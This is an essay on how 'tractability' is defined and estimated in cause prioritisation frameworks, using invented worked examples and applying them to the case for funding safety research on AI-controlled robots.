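# Tractability as a criterion for choosing AI safety research: useful directions versus solving the problem

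## What tractability means in cause prioritisation

In cause prioritisation, funders and researchers compare problems to decide where money and working time will do the most good. Tractability is one of three criteria they use, along with importance and neglectedness. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a mid-2026 white paper from a new nonprofit, the Physical AI Safety Institute, argues that research on the safety of AI-controlled robots meets all three. A footnote explains that the paper calls a problem "tractable" if researchers can readily find useful directions that are "amenable to progress", even if a full solution would be hard to reach. From the three criteria, the paper concludes that such research is likely to be highly valuable. It supports this inference by citing *Strategic Cause Selection*, in which Coefficient Giving, a large funder, describes how it picks causes. Whether the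 conclusion follows depends on what "tractable" has to mean for the three criteria together to justify spending more.

The robots in question run on robot foundation models (RFMs). For decades roboticists built a separate controller for each task, such as stitching wounds or climbing stairs. An RFM is a single large model that takes an instruction in ordinary language, such as "unload the truck", along with sensor data like camera images, and produces movement commands. NVIDIA's GR00T N1 is an example. A common kind of RFM is the vision-language-action model, or VLA. In one popular method, developers start with a model already trained on images and text. The model reads and writes in tokens, small units from a fixed vocabulary, and developers reassign the tokens it uses least to represent robot actions. They then train it further on recordings of people steering a robot by remote control,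 each paired with the task's instruction and the camera images, until it produces tokens that reproduce the movements. Other designs add a separate component for actions. These robots can act on the world with no person in between, and the Physical AI Safety Institute lists harms ranging from deliberate misuse and misaligned goals to accidents and lost privacy.

### Where the criterion came from

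The three criteria go back to Holden Karnofsky's work around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, an exploratory project of the charity evaluator GiveWell that later became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving. In *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs*, Karnofsky (2013) moved the unit of comparison from the single charity to the "cause", roughly a set of problems whose workers deal with one another and need overlapping knowledge. He wanted causes with unusually little philanthropic funding relative to their importance and tractability, but he did not define tractability. His *GiveWell Labs Update (September 2013)* uses the word in connection with political timing, calling criminal justice reform an unusually tractable political cause because results below the federal level might come within a few years.

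*Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas* (Karnofsky, May 2014) explicitly defined tractability as the prospects of a "victory" in a policy area over the short or long term. It also considered importance, meaning how much humanitarian benefit a victory would bring, and crowdedness (the reverse of neglectedness), meaning how much of the existing advocacy already pushed for similar goals. A victory could be small, medium or large, and meant changing a policy or defending one against a change for the worse. This early definition therefore tied tractability to an outcome that could fall well short of ending the problem. Karnofsky thought he could recognise a cause with an open window of opportunity and a crowded cause stuck in stalemate, but could not distinguish among the causes in between.

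Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, put a number on the word in a December 2014 essay, *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*. He took a research problem whose solution arrives all at once, and asked what an extra dollar spent on it today is worth. Let z be all the resources spent on the problem so far, and let B be the benefit of having the solution this year instead of next. He assumed that the extra dollar raises the chance of a solution this year by k/z, where k is a constant. The more people have already spent, the less one more dollar adds. The expected benefit of the dollar is then

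k × B / z

Here B corresponds to importance, 1/z to neglectedness and k to tractability. Raising total spending by 1% costs z/100 dollars, and each of those dollars adds k/z to the chance of success, so together they add k/100. Tractability is therefore the increase in the chance of a solution per proportional increase in resources. Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce Karnofsky's three criteria, and he took the match as some evidence that they were sound.

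The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours adopted the quantitative approach in 2016, crediting Cotton-Barratt's work. It had been scoring "solvability", its name for tractability, on a qualitative scale, and switched to the percentage of a problem that doubling the resources would be expected to solve. It suggested that a doubling might cut the damage by 10% to 100% where progress is easy, and by only 1% where progress is slow.

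### The formula

The EA Forum's *ITN framework*, a wiki entry on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, gives the version now in general use as three ratios (ITN stands for importance, tractability and neglectedness):

- importance = good done / % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra dollar

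Multiplying the three ratios cancels the intermediate units. The percentage solved is the denominator of the first ratio and the numerator of the second, and the percentage increase in resources is the denominator of the second and the numerator of the third. The result is good done per extra dollar, which is what a funder wants to know. The entry credits the ratios to Cotton-Barratt's work of late 2014, but his essay from that December has only the compact form. Cotton-Barratt (2016) spelled out the longer factorisation in a talk, *Prospecting for Gold*. He described the middle term as an elasticity, meaning the proportion of a solution that a proportional increase in work produces.

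An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a problem does $1 billion of harm, and people currently spend $10 million on it.

- Solving all of it would be worth $1 billion, so each percentage point solved is worth $10 million.
- Experts expect a doubling of resources, a 100% increase, to solve 5% of the problem. That makes 0.05 percentage points solved for each 1% increase.
- One extra dollar on top of $10 million is an increase of 0.00001%.

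The product, $10,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.00001, is $5 of good per extra dollar. Calculating it directly gives the same answer, since the additional $10 million prevents 5% of $1 billion in harm, or $50 million. This is an average over the doubling. If returns diminish, as the framework normally assumes, the first of those dollars does more than $5 of good and the last does less. For problems where returns stay constant or increase, the EA Forum entry points to a variant by William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder that replaces neglectedness with leverage.

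### Full solutions, shares solved and useful directions

Someone who calls a problem tractable may mean any of three things. One is that people could fully solve it, by eliminating the harm or making it negligibly likely. Another is that doubling the resources would solve some given share of the problem. The weakest is that useful research directions exist and yield results when people pursue them. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged in his talk that some people's notions of tractability differed from his own.

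The formula uses the share-solved sense of tractability, so it has no term for whether a full solution is possible. In the example, even if no one could prevent four-fifths of the $1 billion in harm, the result would still be $5 per dollar as long as a doubling prevented 5% of the total. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* even allows scale to be defined as the good done by solving 10% of a problem, provided the other factors use the same measure. The share is also an expected value. A 10% chance of solving the whole problem scores the same as a guaranteed 10% reduction, so work with a low chance of success can still count as tractable.

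A problem can be solvable in principle and still not be tractable. Cotton-Barratt's example is sending people to other stars, which may be achievable one day but is necessarily hard and not solvable soon, so more money now would add almost nothing to the chance of success. Feasibility still matters for problems that are all or nothing. In his 2014 model, tractability rises and falls with the probability that anyone ever succeeds, so a perpetual motion machine scores close to zero. Injuries from household robots are not all or nothing, because preventing half of them is still worth something.

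The formula does not require a full solution, so the Physical AI Safety Institute's refusal to promise one is consistent with it. However, the phrase "amenable to progress" in the same footnote could mean progress on the research direction or progress on the problem, and the formula requires progress on the problem.

If two research groups work on the problem in the invented example, and each year they publish findings that other researchers use, the problem is tractable in the useful-directions sense. Yet the middle ratio could be almost anything. If doubling the groups' budgets leads to methods that prevent 5% of the harm, an extra dollar does $5 of good. If the methods prevent 0.05%, it does five cents of good. If nobody who builds the dangerous product adopts them, the extra dollar does nothing for the problem, however good the papers are. The footnote's definition fits all three cases,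 so a funder cannot use it to tell which one holds.

Useful directions are still relevant. If nobody can name a promising line of work, more resources would probably solve only a small share of the problem, unless the money goes into finding one. 80,000 Hours treats promising interventions as evidence about solvability. Its rules of thumb are to check whether proven interventions exist, whether unproven ones can be tested cheaply, and whether a related area has a good track record. The institute makes the last kind of argument. It expects techniques from better-studied fields to carry over to robots, and gives three cases where some already have. But 80,000 Hours also asks how much of the problem an intervention could solve and how likely it is to do so before it assigns a score, on a scale from 0.01% of the problem to all of it. The useful-directions sense of tractability doesn't include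 those two questions.

There is also a risk of counting the same advantage twice. The institute reports that well-chosen problems yield "publishable progress in a single research cycle", so that newcomers can contribute at once. This may be partly because hardly anyone has worked on RFM safety yet, so the easy results remain. That is a real advantage, but the formula already counts it under neglectedness. Karnofsky wrote in 2014 that one can't fully assess tractability in isolation from crowdedness, and 80,000 Hours offers its quantitative version partly to avoid double counting. It separates the two by defining tractability as the share of the problem that each doubling of the field would solve, whether that means adding five people to a field of five or five thousand to a field of five thousand.

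The footnote's restriction is easily lost when others restate the argument. In a post on the white paper by Bear Häon and Kaylene Stocking, Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson summarise its case as saying that physical AI safety is "important, neglected and tractable", and say they agree with the arguments. A reader who knows "tractable" from the formula could reasonably take it as a claim about how much of the problem more funding would solve.

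### What the cited funder means by it

Coefficient Giving, whose statement the institute cites and dates to 2025, defines tractability more loosely than the formula does, without percentages. It asks "Can philanthropic funding contribute to significant progress?" and prefers causes where extra resources have a clear way to produce results. Its examples are proven interventions that need scaling, promising research that lacks funds, and coordination that could lead to government action. The institute is not misusing this source, since the second example is close to what the institute has in mind.

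Still, the funder asks about significant progress, and its main example measures that progress by changes in the people affected. Lead poisoning counted as tractable because there were known ways to prevent it. After a 2019 study found high levels of lead in turmeric in Bangladesh and local authorities acted, a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%. A funder can put a figure like that in the middle ratio, but not a count of published papers.

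Coefficient Giving also says it now gives tractability somewhat less weight than in its early years, and importance significantly more. It has found tractability hard to judge over the medium term, because a cause that looks hopeless in its second year may become tractable by its fifth. It cites its early support for the American movement to allow more housing construction, which has since won major reforms in New York and California. It concludes that early money in neglected and seemingly intractable fields can bring unusually large returns. A funder who reasons like this won't reject physical AI safety for lack of a good estimate of how much of the problem the work would solve. But the funder will also give the institute less credit for showing that useful directions exist, so the case for funding will depend more on how much harm these robots could do.

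## Defining the problem and what counts as progress

Whether a problem is tractable depends on how the problem is defined, how success is measured, the budget and the time available. Changing any of these can make a tractable problem intractable, so anyone judging a claim of tractability should first write down all four.

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, defined importance and tractability before asking 53 specialists to rate 105 research areas in AI reliability and security. Each respondent rated only areas they knew, by saying how far they agreed with two statements. An area counted as important if solving its core challenges and putting the solutions to use would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing more than $10 billion of economic damage. It counted as tractable if about $10 million of extra investment over two years would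 bring "significant, measurable advancements".

The respondents rated eight areas as highly important but not tractable, which here means only that $10 million wouldn't get far in two years. Some were security engineering, such as controlling who has access to a model, and others involved understanding how models reason internally. O'Brien and colleagues think these areas probably need larger programmes lasting several years, and acknowledge that their definitions put such work at a disadvantage. The ratings are rough, since only a few people rated each area (three, for the importance of the top-ranked one).

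The budget matters because the same sum can be large for one field and trivial for another. 80,000 Hours puts annual spending on global health at about $300 billion, and spending against factory farming at under $100 million. An extra $10 million would increase spending against factory farming by at least 10%, and spending on global health by about 0.003%. Some budgets are also too small to buy any progress. According to the Physical AI Safety Institute, meaningful research on the safety of robot foundation models typically requires a physical robot, simulation software and a lot of computing power, and few academic groups have all three.

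The period matters partly because research takes time to pay off and partly because other people keep working on the problem. 80,000 Hours suggests considering where resources are heading as well as where they are now. The institute does this when it sets aside ordinary robot failures, such as freezing or breaking a glass, because manufacturers must fix those before anyone will buy the product. A ten-year grant to fix them might appear to achieve a lot while adding very little to what manufacturers would do anyway.

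The measure of success can matter even more. Suppose padding on a household robot's arms prevents half of the injuries the robot causes, nearly all of them bruises. Padding then solves half the problem if we measure the number of injuries, but it might solve only 2% if we measure medical costs, and none of it if we count only harms that reach the threshold of 100 deaths or $10 billion.

The Physical AI Safety Institute plans to judge its success by how many new researchers enter the field and by the quality of shared resources such as benchmarks and courses. Those are reasonable targets for an organisation that trains people. In the ITN formula, however, new researchers are an increase in resources, which is the denominator of tractability. If they also counted as progress, every field would be perfectly tractable, because any increase in researchers would count as an equal increase in progress.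 A funder still needs to know whether the added researchers reduce the harm, and by how much.

### Why narrow problems tend to score better

80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones. For instance, malaria looks more pressing than global health because it is an especially promising part of global health to work on. To see how this happens, suppose that the $1 billion of harm in the previous section's invented problem comes from household robots, half from deliberate misuse and half from accidents, and that the $10 million of spending is split equally between the two.

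| Problem | Harm | Current spending | Share solved by a doubling | Good per extra dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harm from household robots | $1 billion | $10 million | 5% | $5 |
| Misuse only | $500 million | $5 million | 9% | $9 |
| Accidents only | $500 million | $5 million | 1% | $1 |

The broad problem's $5 score is an average of a good opportunity and a poor one. If a donor can direct money to misuse alone, $9 is the right figure. But it would be a mistake to compare that $9 with the score for another problem, such as dangerous toys, that nobody has divided up in the same way, because that problem may also contain a $9 opportunity.

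### Counting neglectedness twice

O'Brien and colleagues ranked research areas by multiplying importance by tractability, and left out neglectedness. They didn't need a separate score for it, because the effect of another $10 million in an area already depends on how much other people have spent there.

Critics of the ITN framework have turned this into a general objection to informal definitions of tractability. People often call a problem tractable when it is easy to make progress on, which most naturally means that a given sum of money would solve a lot of it. But a funder who knows how much of the problem that sum would solve needs only the problem's importance to work out the value of the money. If the next $10 million will prevent 5% of the invented harm, the funder can calculate the return of $5 per dollar without looking up current spending. Multiplying by neglectedness as well gives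 the wrong answer.

The same objection applies to the useful-directions sense of tractability. The Physical AI Safety Institute calls its field neglected because few papers have tried techniques such as jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety training) on robot foundation models. It calls the field tractable because many techniques may transfer from "other, less neglected fields", and this argument may rest partly on the same fact.

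The error can be large. Suppose two fields are alike except that one has 10 researchers and the other has 1,000, and each doubling of either field solves the same share of its problem. One more researcher is a 10% increase for the small field and a 0.1% increase for the large one, so adding a researcher does about 100 times as much good in the small field. If an assessor sees how quickly newcomers to the small field get results, rates it 100 times as tractable, and then multiplies by another 100 for neglectedness, the small field will look 10,000 times better.

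One way to avoid this is to ask how easy it would be to find good directions if both fields were equally crowded. Part of the institute's case would still hold, because there is reason to expect methods for studying vision-language models to work on robot models built from them, however many people are in the field. But there would no longer be a stock of obvious transfers that nobody has tried. The assessor has to imagine this situation, setting aside what they know about how few people work on robot safety. The alternative is to estimate progress per dollar and drop neglectedness altogether.

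### Replies from defenders of the framework

The critics also object to the formal version because anyone who knows all three of its factors already knows the cost-effectiveness. They would rather estimate cost-effectiveness directly wherever they can.

Defenders reply that the separate factors are easier to estimate. Most people couldn't say what an extra $1,000 of AI safety research would achieve, but they may have a better idea of how much harm is at stake, how much the field spends, and how far it would get with twice as many researchers. Absurd values for these factors are also easier to notice. The critics doubt that the effect of doubling the number of researchers is any easier to estimate, because that still requires a rough idea of what a solution would cost.

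80,000 Hours recommends direct comparison when good data exist, as in health economics, where researchers can often calculate the cost of an extra year of healthy life. It offers the framework for areas without such data, including political advocacy and original research. That seems reasonable. Safety research on robot foundation models is too new to have a record of injuries prevented per dollar, so a funder has to estimate its value from separate factors.

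A draft forum post, *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework*, defends the formula mathematically. Let G be the good done, P the percentage of the problem solved, R the percentage increase in resources and x the dollars spent. For a very small increase in spending, the formula becomes

dG/dx = dG/dP × dP/dR × dR/dx

This is the chain rule from calculus, and it holds for any returns curve smooth enough to have a slope. The post correctly concludes that the formal version does not assume diminishing returns, so it would also work for a problem where the first few million dollars go on setting up and achieve little. This flexibility comes from tractability, dP/dR, which depends on the shape of the returns. The post mistakenly attributes it to neglectedness, dR/dx, which is just 100 divided by current spending.

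The post also concedes that the factors are not independent, so multiplying a best guess for each can give the wrong answer. Suppose a problem is equally likely to be large and hard or small and easy. In the large case it does $1.9 billion of harm and a doubling solves 1% of it, which is worth $19 million. In the small case it does $100 million of harm and a doubling solves 9%, which is worth $9 million. The expected value of a doubling is $14 million. But the average harm is $1 billion and the average share solved is 5%, and multiplying those averages gives $50 million. The post describes a full correction as impractical and considers the effect somewhat overblown, but in this example a funder would do better to work out each case separately and average the results.

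None of these replies fixes the useful-directions definition, because it doesn't relate progress to a sum of money or to a percentage increase in funding. A funder therefore can't tell whether to multiply tractability, defined this way, by neglectedness or leave neglectedness out.

### How much of the problem a direction can reach

A funder who uses the formal definition can still go wrong by assuming that a research direction addresses a whole problem when it can affect only part of it. For example, a method for detecting when someone has hijacked a household robot would not prevent accidents or detect an owner who uses the robot to hurt someone. If the method could prevent only 5% of the $1 billion in harm even with unlimited money, its reachable share is 5%.

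Now suppose researchers spend $1 million a year on the method, and that doubling this would solve 20% of the part it can reach. The share of the whole problem solved is

reachable share × share of the reachable part solved = 5% × 20% = 1%

The extra $1 million prevents $10 million of harm, or $10 per dollar. A funder who applied the direction's 20% success rate to the whole problem would expect twenty times as much: $200 million, or $200 per dollar.

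A direction can be a good investment even if it can solve only a small share of the problem. The detection method prevents $10 of harm per dollar spent, compared with an average of $5 for household robots as a whole. But it could prevent at most $50 million of harm, so the money would soon have to go elsewhere. The correction also has to include the chance that the method doesn't work at all. If there is a 50% chance that hijackers would easily get round it, the expected share solved falls from 1% to 0.5%.

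A funder can account for the method's limited reach in either importance or tractability. They can count the whole $1 billion as importance and use 1% for tractability, or count only the $50 million that the method can reach and use 20%. Both give $10 million. Making both adjustments at once gives $500,000, which is 20 times too low.

Technical research can address only some of the eight kinds of physical AI risk listed by the Physical AI Safety Institute. The institute considers five of them especially amenable to technical solutions, and the other three include job losses and the concentration of power. No single technique is likely to address all five, since a method that stops a robot from leaking private information may do nothing to stop it from dropping a kettle.

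### Making a problem look better by widening it

Although narrow problems tend to score better, it is also possible to raise a score by making a problem broader. The trick relies on a rule of thumb that most problems differ in tractability by no more than a factor of 100. It works like this:

- Start with the household robots, where an extra dollar does $5 of good.
- Widen the problem to include every harm that autonomous machines might do over the next few centuries. Suppose that makes it 1,000 times as important, or $1 trillion.
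- Suppose almost nobody works on the added harms, so current spending stays at about $10 million and neglectedness hardly changes.
- Apply the rule of thumb and assume that tractability has fallen by a factor of 100 at most, from 5% to 0.05%.

A doubling now appears to prevent $500 million of harm, or $50 per dollar. This makes the work look 10 times better, but the money would pay for the same research on household robots, which still prevents $50 million of harm, or 0.005% of $1 trillion. Tractability has actually fallen by a factor of 1,000, and each dollar still prevents $5 of harm.

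The mistake is to apply the rule of thumb to harms that nobody can yet affect. People can make it without trying to mislead anyone, because they naturally describe success in broad terms. For example, a research programme's reasonable-sounding goal of "making AI-controlled robots safe" covers wars and power grabs decades from now as well as next year's kitchen accidents. When tractability is estimated accurately, widening a problem this way usually lowers its score, because the new parts are harder to affect than the old ones.

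It can still be reasonable to consider a broad problem, because one piece of work sometimes helps with many parts of it. A reliable emergency stop, for example, might help with accidents, hijackings and misaligned goals. In that case it makes sense to treat the harm that the shared work could prevent as a problem of its own, and to leave out the rest of the broad problem.

### Comparing a broad harm with a narrow budget

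The last common error is to define a problem broadly when measuring its importance and narrowly when measuring its neglectedness. Suppose that specialist safety researchers spend $1 million of the $10 million spent on household robots, and manufacturers and regulators spend the other $9 million. Someone who counts all $1 billion of harm but only the researchers' budget will think that doubling the effort costs $1 million. If they also assume that a doubling solves 5% of the problem, they will expect $50 of good per dollar. But another $1 million increases total spending by only 10%. If progress is roughly even over the doubling, that increase solves about 0.5% of the problem and does $5 of good per dollar.

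For this reason, 80,000 Hours says to use the same definition of the problem when assessing scale and neglectedness. Its method usually counts only direct effort, meaning work by people deliberately trying to solve the problem, because indirect effort is hard to measure. Most progress against ageing, for example, probably comes from biomedical research with other aims. To compensate for leaving out indirect effort, 80,000 Hours lowers its estimate of how much a doubling of direct effort would solve. That keeps the calculation consistent, but a funder who counts only direct effort without lowering the estimate will get an inflated result.

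This matters for robots because the boundary of the field is unclear. The Physical AI Safety Institute acknowledges decades of research on safe robotics but mostly sets it aside because it deals with robots built for narrow tasks, where engineers can define safety as something like not hitting anyone. Yet the institute's list of risks includes accidental physical harm, which that research may help to prevent. The institute's argument for tractability also makes spending on robot safety harder to count. If safety techniques for chatbots transfer to robots, some of the money spent on chatbot safety is also indirect spending on robot safety. The institute argues that the techniques don't transfer automatically, so only part of that money should count, but the more easily they transfer, the less neglected robot safety is.

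### Stating a tractability claim

A claim that avoids these problems can fit into two sentences:

> Adding *this much money* to the *current total* spent on *this direction* over *this period* would be expected to solve *this share* of *this problem*, as measured by *this outcome*. Even with unlimited money, the direction could solve at most *this share* of the problem.

For the hypothetical detection method, the claim might read: "Researchers will spend $1 million next year on detecting hijacked household robots. Another $1 million would prevent an expected 1% of the harm that household robots do, measured by medical costs and property damage. Even with unlimited money, detection could prevent at most 5% of that harm."

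The Physical AI Safety Institute names some directions and gives a rough timeframe, saying that making real progress "this year" is not a daunting challenge. It does not estimate what share of the harm a given amount of money would prevent.

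## Estimating how much of a problem more resources would solve

Judging how tractable a problem is requires estimating how much of it extra money would solve. This is hard for research, because nobody knows how much a discovery will cost until someone has made it.

### A model for problems of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt showed how to get a rough figure from almost no information in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, the essay that opened the series containing his k × B / z formula. The method is for one-off problems, such as answering a research question or changing a law, where a funder can't guess the cost even to the nearest factor of ten. It isn't meant for repetitive work like proofreading, where the first hundred pages show how long the next hundred will take. It has five steps:

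1. Assume that the problem has a difficulty D. Until total spending reaches D the problem stays entirely unsolved, and at D it is completely solved.
2. Nobody knows D, so spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, from the lowest plausible cost, a, to an upper limit, b. D is then as likely to lie between $10 million and $20 million as between $20 million and $40 million.
3. The chance of success by the time spending reaches z is the fraction of that scale covered so far, ln(z/a) / ln(b/a).
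4. Now suppose people have spent R without success. D must be more than R, so discard everything below R and scale up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 1.
5. Doubling the total from R to 2R covers a length of ln 2 on a remaining scale of length ln(b/R).

As long as 2R is no more than b, this gives

chance that a doubling succeeds = ln 2 / ln(b/R)

If researchers have spent $1 million and the upper limit is $1 billion, b/R is 1,000 and the chance that the next doubling of spending solves the problem is 0.69 / 6.9, or about 10%. This is because spending must double about ten times to get from $1 million to $1 billion, and each doubling is equally likely to be the one that works.

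The result depends surprisingly little on the upper limit, the hardest number to guess. The chance is 15% with a limit of $100 million and 5% with one of $1 trillion. For a small increase in spending, the model also gives a value for k in the earlier formula of 1 / ln(b/R), or about 0.14 when b/R is 1,000.

Cotton-Barratt describes deep uncertainty as a state in which you give no tenfold range of costs, such as $10 million to $100 million, more than a 30% chance of including the cost of solving the problem. If that chance is spread evenly across the doublings within the range, each doubling gets at most about 9% before work begins. An estimate of around 10% therefore mostly reflects the funder's ignorance and gives no information about robots or any other subject.

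A funder who knows something about the subject should use that knowledge. Suppose a safety method for household robots will need $5 million of trials on physical robots, however quickly someone thinks of the method. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million then has no chance of completing it, whatever chance the formula gives.

The model also assumes that the problem is solvable and that b would be enough. As a result, each failed doubling raises the estimated chance that the next one will succeed. After eight failed doublings in the $1 million example, the chance for the ninth is about 50%, because little of the range where D could lie remains. Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. Under that distribution, each doubling has the same chance of success, however many have failed.

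Neither version allows for problems that are impossible. In the comments on a reposted copy of the essay, Cotton-Barratt proposes multiplying the value of the work by the probability that the problem can be solved at all. If that probability is 50%, the 10% chance becomes 5%. The probability that the problem is solvable should also fall as failures accumulate, and would be 33% after five of the ten doublings have failed.

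### Fields made up of many problems

Much of AI safety research consists of many separate problems, and solving some is useful even if others remain. Cotton-Barratt argues that in fields like this, returns will be roughly logarithmic in practice as well as in expectation. He assumes that the problems' difficulty spans several orders of magnitude, that harder problems aren't systematically more valuable, and that no single discovery is worth far more than all the others.

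Suppose a field has ten problems that cost $10,000 each to solve, ten that cost $100,000 and ten that cost $1 million, all equally valuable. Researchers who start with the easiest will solve the first ten for $100,000, the next ten for another $1 million and the last ten for another $10 million. Solving each group costs ten times as much as solving the one before and does the same amount of good.

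Researchers don't know in advance which problems are easy, but this may not matter much. Cotton-Barratt also modelled a field that divides its resources equally among all its problems and works on them in parallel. If returns are logarithmic, an extra dollar does half as much good after 2,000 units of spending as after 1,000. In a simulated field of 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, the value of an extra dollar fell by a factor of 1.4 rather than 2. With 200 problems spread over a wider range of difficulty, it fell by a factor of 1.9.

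Cotton-Barratt also gives real-world evidence for logarithmic returns. If returns are logarithmic and resources grow exponentially, output should grow by the same amount each year. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher found this pattern in science in 1978, when he compared first-rate discoveries with the resources going into research. Cotton-Barratt adds that the number of new drugs approved in the United States each year has not kept pace with exponentially growing spending. In manufacturing, each doubling of production tends to cut costs by a fixed percentage. Quality of life also seems to rise roughly with the logarithm of consumption.

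He uses medical research to show how to turn such a pattern into an estimate. If resources grow by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, each 3% increase adds about 0.6 months. At that rate, resources double in about 23 years, so a doubling adds roughly 14 months of healthy life.

This evidence is fairly loose, but it makes logarithmic returns a reasonable default. Cotton-Barratt chose examples that fit his prediction and asked readers to send him cases where it fails. He also accepts that the drug figures may have other causes.

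Cotton-Barratt expects the logarithmic pattern to break down at the beginning and end of a field, with higher returns at the beginning. He cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number of contributors. In mature fields the relationship was logarithmic, but in new ones the number of first-rate contributors grew with the square root of the total, so doubling the total gave about 41% more of them. This is mildly encouraging for a field as young as the safety of robot foundation models. But Cotton-Barratt considers it unclear how well the number of first-rate contributors reflects a field's progress, and it is an even less direct measure of injuries prevented.

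### The 80,000 Hours solvability scale

80,000 Hours converts estimates like these into a score, where every two points represent a factor of ten. The first two columns of this table give the scale, and the third gives the value of b/R that would produce the same figure in Cotton-Barratt's model.

| Solvability score | Share of the problem a doubling would solve | Equivalent b/R |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 2 |
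| 6 | 10% | about 1,000 |
| 4 | 1% | about 10^30 |
| 2 | 0.1% | about 10^301 |
| 0 | 0.01% | about 10^3010 |

The scale and the model can go in the same table because 80,000 Hours scores the share of a problem it expects more resources to solve. A 10% chance of a full solution therefore gets the same score as a certain 10% reduction. 80,000 Hours concedes that people who dislike risk may value the first less, but considers the equal score a good approximation.

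Uncertainty about cost can explain a score of 6, but not a score of 4 or below. For a doubling of resources to have only a 1% chance of solving the problem, the possible cost would have to extend to 10^30 times what people have already spent, which is far more than the world economy could supply. So anyone who gives a low score needs another reason, such as thinking that the problem is probably impossible, that success is clearly a long way off, or that only a small share of the work is reachable.

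80,000 Hours calls solvability the hardest of its factors to score. Where existing methods have a track record, as in global health, it can use their cost-effectiveness. Where progress depends on new techniques, it relies on judgement, ideally backed by a survey of experts. It looks for proven interventions, interventions that can be tested cheaply, and success in related areas. It also considers whether anything could make a huge contribution, even if it probably won't work. It starts by assuming that an intervention isn't very effective and raises its estimate only as far as the evidence justifies.

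The scale has no negative scores, although some work makes problems worse. According to one forum commenter, Luke Muehlhauser has said that almost all the AI governance interventions he looks into are as likely to do harm as good. If the harms and benefits were also of similar size, the share of the problem these interventions would be expected to solve would be close to zero, even if people could name many of them.

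### Kwa's argument that tractability varies little

The scale covers a factor of 10,000. Kwa (2022) argues in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* that most real problems fall within a narrower range. The rule of thumb that made widening a problem look worthwhile in the previous section comes from this paper.

Kwa assumes logarithmic returns and starts with a typical problem, which a doubling of resources has a 10% chance of solving. A problem ten times less tractable would have a 1% chance per doubling, so reaching even a 10% chance would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources. Kwa thinks humanity could do much better than that on most problems solvable in theory, including starting a colony on Mars. A doubling would completely solve a problem ten times more tractable than the typical one, but opportunities that good are rare among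 problems that are also large and neglected. Most problems therefore have between a 1% and a 100% chance of being solved per doubling, a hundredfold range.

The argument helps answer a common reason for dismissing large problems. Kwa imagines someone who accepts that one cause is 300 times larger than another but suggests that the larger one might also be 100 times less tractable. Under logarithmic returns that is a strong claim, and anyone making it should be able to say what makes one of the causes unusual.

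Kwa gives three situations in which a problem can fall well outside the range:

- **Returns are far from logarithmic.** Kwa's example is a pile of rubbish in a back garden, where each dollar removes about the same amount. Suppose clearing the whole pile costs $10,000. If the owner has spent $100, a doubling removes 1% of it. If the owner has spent $5,000, a doubling removes all that is left. For problems like this, Kwa recommends estimating the share solved per dollar and leaving out neglectedness.
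- **The problem may be impossible in principle.** The laws of physics might forbid teleportation.
- **There is no plan of attack.** Even if teleportation is possible, nobody knows which experiment would bring it closer. Kwa quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said that Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because "we do not have an attack".

The useful-directions sense of tractability is relevant to the third exception. If the Physical AI Safety Institute is right that researchers can readily identify useful directions, robot safety has a plan of attack, and a funder has one less reason to score its tractability near zero. The score could still be anywhere from 1% to 100%, so the value of an extra dollar could vary by a factor of 100.

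The range also depends on what people call a problem. One commenter on Kwa's post imagines that a researcher will solve AI alignment after 20 years of work. The day before the researcher finishes, "solve alignment" and "solve the part that will be finished tomorrow" describe the same work and have received the same resources. But the first is much more important, so the second must be much more tractable for the work to have the same value under both descriptions. Another commenter suggests that people tend to define problems so that they are mostly unsolved but not hopelessly large. Few would describe global undernourishment as more than 90% solved, though fewer than 10% of people are undernourished. If people do tend to define problems this way, part of the similarity Kwa describes comes from their definitions.

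### Whether failed work is evidence of difficulty

Another commenter objects that time spent on a problem without success is evidence that the problem is intractable. In Cotton-Barratt's model, failure is instead evidence that the problem is more tractable, as in the example of eight failed doublings.

Commenters on Kwa's post test this with the example of a high-school student who has spent 100 hours on a problem without solving it. One commenter puts the student's chance of solving it in another 100 hours at more than 1%, since the student might find a trick. Another thinks less than 1% is reasonable if the student can't get hints or learn anything new, because by then the student has probably tried every tool they know. The first commenter later agrees that the answer depends partly on whether the student can learn new material, and thinks a whole academic field is less likely to get stuck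 than one student.

When a funder isn't sure how hard a problem is, each failure lowers the estimated chance that more resources will solve it. Suppose the problem is equally likely to be moderate, where each doubling of resources has a 20% chance of solving it, or very hard, where each has a 1% chance. The first doubling then has a 10.5% chance. Ten failed doublings are much more likely if the problem is very hard, so after them the probability that it is moderate falls from 50% to 11%, and the chance that the next doubling solves it falls to 3%.

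Ten doublings is a thousandfold increase in total effort, and few safety fields have a record that long. A field that has grown from five researchers to twenty has doubled its workforce twice. Two failures in the same example would lower the chance only from 10.5% to 8.5%. Years of disappointing results from a tiny group are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, unless the group has learned something specific about why its methods fail.

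### The Riemann hypothesis

Kwa's other example of a very hard problem was the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how regularly the prime numbers occur. Kwa guessed that with 1,000 times the resources, humanity's chance of solving it would be much higher than 10%.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checking programs had accepted it.

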